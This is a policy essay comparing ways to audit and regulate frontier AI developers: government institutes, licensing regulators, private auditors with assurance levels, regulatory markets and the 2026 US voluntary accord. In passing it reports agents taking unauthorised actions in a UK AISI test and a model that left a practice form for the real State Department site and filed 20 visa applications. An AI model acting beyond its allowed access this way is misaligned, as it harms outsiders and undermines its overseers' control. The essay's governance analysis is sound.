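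Separating the institute from the regulator would work only if developers believed in the separation. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted UK AISI to share information with regulators for defined purposes, partly to help them deal with companies that broke their commitments. If everything the institute learned could reach the regulator, a sensible company would treat the institute's testers as inspectors. The regulator would have to repeat the tests itself if the institute could share nothing. A compromise might be to pass on only findings that crossed a preset limit, along with any evidence that the company had misled the testers.

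### Testing and judging in one body

A body that designs a test, marks it and then uses the result to decide a company's future has little reason to look for flaws in the test. UK AISI has made mistakes, including the set-up error in its Zero Energy cyber range. A research body can admit such mistakes fairly easily, but this would be much harder if the flawed test had lost a developer months of sales and the developer was preparing to sue.

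Under ControlAI's plan, the regulator would enforce a ban on AI systems escaping their designated environments. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions against outsiders. If UK AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself.

Many regulators both inspect companies and penalise them, and courts hear the appeals. A single body doing both would also be quicker than two. UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the model's safety report came out, which would have left a separate regulator little time to read the results, let alone hear the company's objections. A law could require developers to submit models earlier, but developers would resent the wait.

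ControlAI would divide the work within the regulator, with a Scientific Advisory Group to inform the board's decisions. The group would add expertise, but it would work too closely with the board to be much of an outside check. The Commons committee has a better plan on this point. It wants companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. If a company could also have outside experts repeat a disputed test, that would answer much of the objection, whichever body held the powers.

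People might also read too much into official approval. UK AISI has refused since 2023 to call any system "safe", because testers can miss things. A hospital buying a model, or a judge hearing a claim against its developer, might take a government licence to mean much more than that testers had spent two weeks looking and found nothing serious. The officials who had granted the licence would also have a reason to defend it when new evidence came in.

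ControlAI's proposal is the most exposed to this, since a licence is permission in advance. A regulator can instead have the power to stop a release without approving each one, as under the EU AI Act for general-purpose models. There would then be no certificate to misread, although people might still be reassured if the regulator did not object. The Commons committee also wants independent scrutiny of high-risk systems before deployment, and a company would surely advertise having passed it. But under the committee's plan, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would at least make clear that no approval was permanent.

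### How far a British power would reach

The Commons committee concedes that companies in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it would struggle to obtain a model that wasn't on sale there. A company could also launch elsewhere while the dispute continued. ControlAI's training and compute licences would have little effect on a model trained in an American data centre.

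Foreign governments could also interfere. In July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technologies, and cited American restrictions on some AI models. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, a British order to share it would leave the company with conflicting legal demands but probably wouldn't get Britain access.

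A power to compel companies to cooperate would be much more useful to CAISI than to UK AISI. In Britain it would mainly be a condition of entering the market, and a company with an urgent reason to release elsewhere could go without British customers for a while. The Commons committee wants Britain to seek an international agreement but to legislate without waiting for one. It has asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access and safety assessments.

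### The British government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. The government has not introduced that legislation (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by mid-October.

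Ministers have since defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. In July 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He also said that UK AISI already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). ITPro's *Reports* quotes him in August as willing to consider compulsory testing if necessary, but preferring to focus on public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

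Narayan's argument is a fair answer to the demand for legal access, as long as voluntary access continues, but it doesn't cover what the government would do about a bad result. In October he urged the companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to AI companies.

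The government had until 14 November to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but an article by Ludlam and colleagues published on 17 November still described the reply as forthcoming. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* isn't due until mid-January 2027, and there was no sign of one by the start of December.

Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November is the closest thing to a response so far. He called for independent checks on developers and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Downing Street statement didn't mention a frontier AI bill or a new regulator.

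## The case for private auditors under public supervision

Burnham wants independent experts to check how AI developers manage risk, but those experts don't have to work for a government. Private accountants already check companies' books, and private laboratories test electrical goods. Some researchers want AI auditing to work similarly, with private organisations examining developers and a public body supervising the auditors.

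One of the main advocates is Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which argues that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

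*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out the proposal in detail and was published to coincide with AVERI's launch. Some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but these co-authors have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

### Why not leave it to governments?

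Brundage and colleagues accept that governments could do some of the auditing, but they think most would struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, or to change their methods as quickly as the models change. UK AISI is a partial counterexample, since by the paper's estimates it has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees combined. Few other governments have managed anything similar, though, and even UK AISI has mostly tested models, which is a much smaller job than examining every developer's records and decisions year after year.

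In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic focus more on incentives. They argue that overseeing AI will require new technology, such as software that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards. Companies spend billions on making AI more powerful and very little on tools for governing it. Government engineers have little to gain from inventing such tools, but a private firm could sell them, and investors could back several competing approaches at once.

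Having several auditors also makes oversight harder to capture. In June 2026 a White House instruction was enough to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. Officials would have found it harder to silence five private organisations, especially if some were abroad. Hadfield and Clark add that competitors would have a reason to expose an auditor that went easy on its clients. An auditor with several clients could also notice that one developer had a much better safeguard than another.

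Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but companies in other industries regularly show their secrets to outsiders. Financial auditors read unpublished accounts, and security firms break into their clients' networks with permission. Before a merger, a small team may study the other company's confidential records in an isolated "clean room". Brundage and colleagues propose adapting these arrangements for AI audits. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and only part of the team would see the most sensitive material.

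Product testing shows how large a private system can become. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to non-public information, so even an excellent test of a public chatbot wouldn't qualify.

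The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm that develops through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out broader social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

The audit would examine the whole company. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this shift from individual models to the organisations that build them. The shift is meant to avoid what the paper calls an "abstraction error", drawing a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it.

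In the biological weapons example, the auditor had to account for later changes to the model, stolen weights, and versions without the classifier. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still help with it when other software divides the work into harmless-looking steps.

Auditors would therefore look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and software. Records of chip use could reveal a large training run that the company hadn't mentioned. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object.

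### The four assurance levels

Some audits can go deeper than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. A level measures how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Type of conclusion |
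|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | "We found no evidence of this danger in this system in the time we had" |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; test logs, decision records and interviews across the company | That the parts it sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" |
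| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and nobody has compromised it | "We can see all major training runs, and there are no large hidden ones" |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Almost nothing, apart from well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them" |

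If a developer claims that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, an auditor at level 1 would test a few versions of the model and read some documents about the safeguards. It might find an obvious danger, but it would have to trust the company about most of what it hadn't tested. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own biological tests, read the records of the release decision, and use a statistical "signature" to check that the tested model was the one in use. This could expose careless work or selectively chosen results, but probably not a determined cover-up.

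At level 3, the company would find it very hard to hide an important model from the auditor. Level 4 assumes that the company may be trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level one day if, for example, the US and China want to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

A level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, according to one very uncertain estimate. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be only 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer the Illinois law covers, so cost alone is a weak reason for a frontier company to refuse an audit.

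As of January 2026, the best practice reached level 1. The paper's example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside evaluators fell short of level 1 because they had only the same access as ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of 2026.

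METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some features of a level 2 audit, but it covered a single incident. A full level 2 audit would take months and examine the company's wider practices.

### Why the higher levels are out of reach

A small action, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave no trace in the records an auditor receives. To rule out hidden models, auditors would need to account for nearly all the company's computing power and have proof of which training run produced each model. Researchers are still developing methods for this. Rewards for whistleblowers could help in the meantime.

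The information most useful to an auditor is often also what a thief would most like to steal. Cryptography may eventually reduce this problem. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a company can prove that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model, but these proofs still need too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. Another method uses protected hardware to keep the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have taken part in trials of this method, but only with small models.

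Levels 3 and 4 also require the auditor to notice changes as they happen. One low-tech solution is to station auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed in September 2026 could be a step toward this.

Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. Level 3 still looked distant in August 2026, when METR had to ask OpenAI for each set of data.

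### Who would audit the auditors?

Somebody also has to check that the auditors do their work properly. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). After Enron collapsed, the US created the PCAOB under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to oversee the firms that audit listed companies.

The AI version would write standards for auditors, subject to the government's final approval. It would itself inspect the auditors' work. For example, it might give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether the two reached the same conclusion. It could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work, and it could impose fines or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a non-profit outside the civil service, it could also pay higher salaries than a government department.

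Accreditation would begin with basic competence in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and specialists could add qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in an audit, which would let academic researchers contribute while they trained. The paper proposes that the evaluation organisations set up this programme themselves, but that the oversight body have the power to revoke accreditation. Once a law had created the oversight body, it would presumably take over the programme.

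To protect the body from capture, Brundage and colleagues propose funding it from several sources and filling much of its board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members. Such shared control is hard to imagine for now, given CAISI's instructions to work for American dominance of international standards, but a purely national body could still do most of the job.

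Illinois and California have each built only one part of this system: mandatory audits in Illinois, and state-designated auditors in California under SB 813.

### Regulatory markets

The auditors in Brundage's plan would report on developers but couldn't give them orders. Hadfield and Clark would give private organisations more power through a regulatory market, an idea they first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer would have to choose one and pay for its services. That regulator could then set technical requirements, monitor the developer and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.

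Hadfield and Clark see private auditing under public supervision as a way to avoid two failures. Legislatures can't write detailed technical rules fast enough. But if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, engineers who work for the regulated companies end up deciding how much harm the public should accept. Even then, the standards may not supply the details. ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic is certified, calls for a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what they mean.

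Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they couldn't compete by being lenient, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcome the government set would lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark describe how licensing might work for companies that red-team models for biological weapons risk. The government would first announce when it expected to issue licences and the date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company. It would then appoint a group of experts to judge the applicants. The experts would start with the general principle that an applicant's work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model wouldn't make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce certain biological toxins. They would decide what counted as "high confidence".

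Companies would submit their methods, and the experts would license the companies whose methods met the principle. Developers could then compare the licensed companies and hire one. The experts would keep reviewing each company's methods and results, often at first, and would make the requirements more specific as they learned what worked.

If a licensed auditor later failed the government's tests, the government could suspend, restrict or revoke its licence. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking, officials could look for money laundering in a random sample of transactions from the banks that a private regulator oversees. To test a company licensed to red-team models for biological weapons risks, officials might attack a model it had passed. If they easily got dangerous help from the model, the company would have to explain why it had missed the problem. The government would hesitate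 to revoke the company's licence unless its clients could move quickly to a competitor.

This would work best for harms common enough to count. A government can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different private regulators, but it can't wait for a few biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company is best. For rare disasters, the experts would have to judge the quality of the testing instead of the outcome. That may still be worthwhile, but it loses much of the simplicity of setting goals for private regulators and letting them choose the method.

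A regulatory market could also work across borders. A private regulator could hold licences from several countries, each with its own requirements, and a developer could choose a regulator that covered all the countries where it wanted to operate. Governments wouldn't have to agree on a common standard first. This could be quite attractive to a country like Britain, which struggles to get access to some American models, as long as the American government let the regulator share its findings.

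### No agreed standard

Brundage and colleagues admit that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. They propose starting with existing rules and promises and having experts fill the gaps. The goals of an audit would stay fairly stable, while the methods would change with the technology. Like the Illinois audit, this approach would more easily catch a company that broke its promises than one that had promised very little.

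Hadfield and Clark have a better answer in principle, since under their proposal the government has to choose the outcome before the market opens. China shows that a state can be very specific. One of its technical standards requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. A model whose safeguards failed against 3 of 200 attacks, as in the earlier example, would easily meet the first requirement. But the Chinese standard relies on banks of test questions, and a pass mark that is reasonable for offensive language would be reckless for biological weapons. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the government can't leave that decision to auditors.

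### A few auditors with a few clients

Competition needs a reasonable number of buyers and sellers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a regulatory market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI. They argue that a supervisor could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than, say, 1,000 AI companies. *Both eyes open* (2023), which presents a formal model of regulatory markets, also suggests that there would be far fewer regulators than companies.

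At the frontier, private auditors wouldn't reduce the government's work much. Five leading American developers have agreements with CAISI, so a government with ten auditors to supervise might find it simpler to supervise the developers directly. Private auditors could still contribute better methods and more staff.

Because there are so few clients, each one provides a large share of its auditor's income. Rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on clients elsewhere in the AI industry. They also call for research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit, since letting companies choose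 their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Hadfield and Clark would cap each regulator's share of the market, make switching easier and use competition law against collusion. A global market would also help by bringing in more clients. These measures might stop one auditor from dominating, but they can't create more frontier developers. If switching is easy, a developer could also threaten to leave to get gentler treatment, and the supervisor would have to catch any auditor that gave in.

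### A supervisor that knows too little

If governments can't hire enough experts to audit AI companies, they may not be able to hire enough to supervise the auditors. This is the most awkward problem for both proposals, because the shortage of government expertise is one of the main reasons for using private auditors.

American aviation shows how delegation can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX aircraft. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues mainly conclude that companies shouldn't certify themselves, and independent auditing would avoid that mistake. But they also warn that a supervisor without its own technical expertise can become a "rubber stamp", which could happen even if the auditors are independent.

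Hadfield and Clark cite the same crashes, along with the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight when they failed before the 2008 financial crisis. They accept that their scheme would still need well-funded supervisors with technical staff, but argue that it would need fewer of them than direct regulation and that the government could compare information from several private regulators. They also acknowledge that the scheme can't make up for a lack of political will. That is a serious limitation in the US, where Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of models.

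Brundage and colleagues rely more on the design of the supervisor. A non-profit that paid competitive salaries could hire people a ministry would lose, and having a second auditor repeat some of the work would expose errors that the supervisor's own staff might miss. This is a reasonable answer, although a government could use the same arrangement to staff a public institute that did the audits itself. Checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than carrying out all of them, but the checkers would have to be nearly as good as the auditors, and both auditors and developers would be trying to hire them.

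## The case for voluntary audits, with government testing limited to national security

US federal policy in 2026 avoids much of this staffing problem by giving the government less to check. Federal agencies test advanced models only when the developer agrees, and only for the dangers the agencies know best, mainly cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The White House expects companies to choose and hire auditors to check the rest. CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading developers. The administration added an executive order in June, a one-page accord with six companies in September, and a list of recommended practices in October.

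### The June order and the August framework

Trump's order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Because the partners get the model before the public does, officials could see a dangerous model well before its public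 release.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also limits its benchmark to cyber capabilities, so government tests for biological and chemical dangers still depend on CAISI's agreements.

At the start of August a White House official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The government still hadn't published the framework in September. Outsiders knew what the order had told officials to design, but not how capable a model must be to count as "covered", which companies had joined, or what officials would do about an alarming result.

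### The accord of 29 September

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes the accord at length. Each company promises four layers of checks:

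- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor

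The accord does not say what the controls must achieve, so a company with modest controls could pass, as it could under the Illinois law. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

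*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump calls the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The six companies agreed to some deadlines later, when they met officials on 3 December. They committed to forming their internal teams and hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Some auditors may therefore start work before their clients have settled the standards for the controls being audited.

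### The practices of 16 October

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are much more detailed than the accord, but they cover only incidents involving AI agents. A law firm's article in the National Law Review explains their new definitions. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks its operator's limits or escapes human oversight. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Misbehavior caused by an attacker's malicious prompt doesn't count, since the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

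The practices recommend that developers prepare for incidents with independent external auditors, drills and a system for scoring severity. After an incident, the developer should preserve the model's weights and the records of its reasoning, and have a model from a different family cross-check the findings. Both steps would have helped METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Still, helping a company prepare for incidents is a narrower job for an auditor than checking its compliance every year, as Illinois will require.

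### The argument from speed

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). In this view, advanced AI is a national security asset, and mandatory review would hold back American models while Chinese developers carried on.

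Clayton doesn't think this means neglecting safety. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together, and with securities markets, where the SEC promotes both investment and investor protection. These are odd examples for a defender of voluntary checks, because an American airliner needs government certification before it can carry passengers, and listed companies must publish audited accounts.

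The delay from a mandatory review would depend on its design. The American AI Security Act would allow up to 60 days, while the voluntary framework already allows up to 30. Developers have more reason to fear the bill's requirement that they carry out the reviewers' recommendations before release, because nobody can predict how long that would take.

China may be showing some restraint too. Its government has sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). In July, CAISI and UK AISI found that a leading Chinese model trailed the best American ones in cyber capability. A delay of a few weeks probably wouldn't end the US lead, though a series of long disputes might.

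### Immature standards

A good law is also hard to write when nobody agrees on what makes a model safe or an audit competent. The accord says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Companies would try out controls and auditing methods first, and Congress could later require the ones that worked.

Good evidence supports this argument. Brundage and colleagues, who want universal auditing, admit that detailed criteria don't exist yet. If Congress had written UK AISI's Zero Energy range into law as a safety test, the two Astra models would have made it outdated almost immediately. NIST can revise a list of voluntary practices much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

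A law can require an audit without specifying the tests. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards and best practices, which can change without new legislation. California has given an agency until 2028 to work out how to designate auditors. Immature standards are therefore a strong reason not to set a pass mark in law, but a weaker reason not to require audits.

Developers may also face more pressure to follow voluntary practices over time. The National Law Review article predicts that courts and others will use the October practices as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A developer that ignored them might have trouble defending its conduct after an accident.

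### Secrecy

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A report explaining which model can attack a certain kind of industrial system, and how, would help criminals and foreign governments before anyone had repaired the system. The June order also protects the companies' secrets by making the government's access to models subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats.

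Keeping the government's role small could also limit a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems containing sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become a target for attackers. A government that audited every aspect of every developer would hold far more of these details.

### Commercial reasons to hire an auditor

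The accord's defenders think developers will want credible checks even if the law doesn't require them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. A hospital or bank may not buy a model it doesn't trust. Anthropic filed in October for a stock market listing, and investors want companies to disclose serious risks before the press reports them.

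Companies also have legal reasons to be careful. Clayton says that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He said of developers whose agents hack a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A developer facing a lawsuit would benefit from an independent report showing that it had taken reasonable care. The Justice Department has announced an AI task force of its own, which will draft guidance on evaluating compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If prosecutors gave companies credit for serious audits, companies would have another reason to pay for them.

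These incentives are real but patchy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers harm by rogue agents. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, describes this as a way to encourage AI companies to report incidents, while Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI. If the relief covers developers, they will have less reason to fear the lawsuits that are supposed to keep them careful.

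Customers also can't reward a good audit if they can't tell it from a bad one. Under the accord, they may learn only that a company has hired an auditor.

### A company can narrow or end the engagement

A developer that dislikes an auditor's questions can restrict the next contract or choose another firm. It can also decline to show the government a model. The Congressional Research Service expects gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

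*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that recent voluntary investigations taught concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. METR's work at OpenAI is the clearest example, because the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that compulsory systems did no better. GovAI reports that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Without a voluntary agreement, METR might never have seen the agents' transcripts. These are fair criticisms of badly drafted laws, but GovAI concludes instead that the laws should be stronger.

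A company that withdrew openly would also annoy the White House and worry its customers. Quietly shortening an auditor's list of questions would be much less risky, because outsiders wouldn't know.

### Nobody monitors compliance

No federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the accord sets no duty or deadline for notifying regulators, according to Delo. The Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator. In May, before the order, Hatheway (2026) wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences.

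An incident involving the State Department shows both the value and a limit of voluntary disclosure. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the incident and disclosed it publicly in October. No law required Anthropic to do so, but the public disclosure came about five months after the first application.

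Other companies have been less forthcoming. Developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

After the visa incident, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and its vice chair, Emil Michael, began designing a process for doing so. Clayton said in October that the force was considering mandatory reporting. The accord's December deadlines make it easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor on time, but they don't help anyone judge how much that auditor gets to see.

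### An unpublished framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though the chosen companies get early access to the most advanced models.

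Officials could answer that if the threshold were published, developers could keep a model just below it and adversaries could learn which capabilities worry the US most. That may justify keeping the threshold secret, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish the procedure: who tests the models, how a developer can dispute a result, and what happens when a model does alarmingly well.

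The federation's own proposal would keep most of the secrecy. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models independently, and the security agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation thinks the extra time and money this would take are manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

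### Why officials and companies accept the price

Officials value secrecy mainly because it allows time to fix vulnerabilities. If the NSA learns that a new model can break into hospital networks, it wants hospitals to secure them before attackers find out. Flexibility is meant to keep the companies talking, since Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with them that doesn't hold back development.

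The companies keep control of their trade secrets and launch dates, and can change auditors or methods when the technology changes. They also gain from the government's help, which may be why OpenAI has, according to the Associated Press, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

But suppose a developer claims its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, and CAISI finds in a classified test that it does. The developer may fix the problem, as developers often have. If it refuses, CAISI can't block the release, and it no longer publishes its assessments. The company's auditor might confirm that every internal control works as intended without knowing about the classified result, because the accord doesn't provide for sharing it. Keeping the result secret protects the public from attackers only if the company acts on it.

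The Super Intelligence Force must send Trump its recommendations by February 2027, and they may include compulsory incident reports. Congress could go further, but Trump can veto any bill, and an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it would be hard to win those votes for a strong law, even though four in five Americans want safety rules that slow AI down if necessary.

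## The case for dividing the work between institutes and private auditors

Under current American policy, CAISI tests for a few dangers and companies hire auditors to check the rest, but this split depends on what the companies will agree to. A government could instead assign each task to whoever is best placed to do it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) try to find a rule for this in *Public vs Private Bodies* by studying who audits nine other high-risk industries.

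### What other industries do

In their account, every audit has three stages: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. A government can do all three or only help write the rules.

Stein and colleagues rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven features. Four make up what they call criticality: how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditor's information is. The other three are how far a few companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much public attention the industry gets. Eight of the cases are American, and the one on online platforms is European.

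| What the audit covers | Average rating | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three stages |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | All three stages |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three stages |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | All three stages, though outsiders collect much of the evidence |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three stages |
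| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | Helps write the rules |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Helps write the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Helps write the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Helps write the rules |

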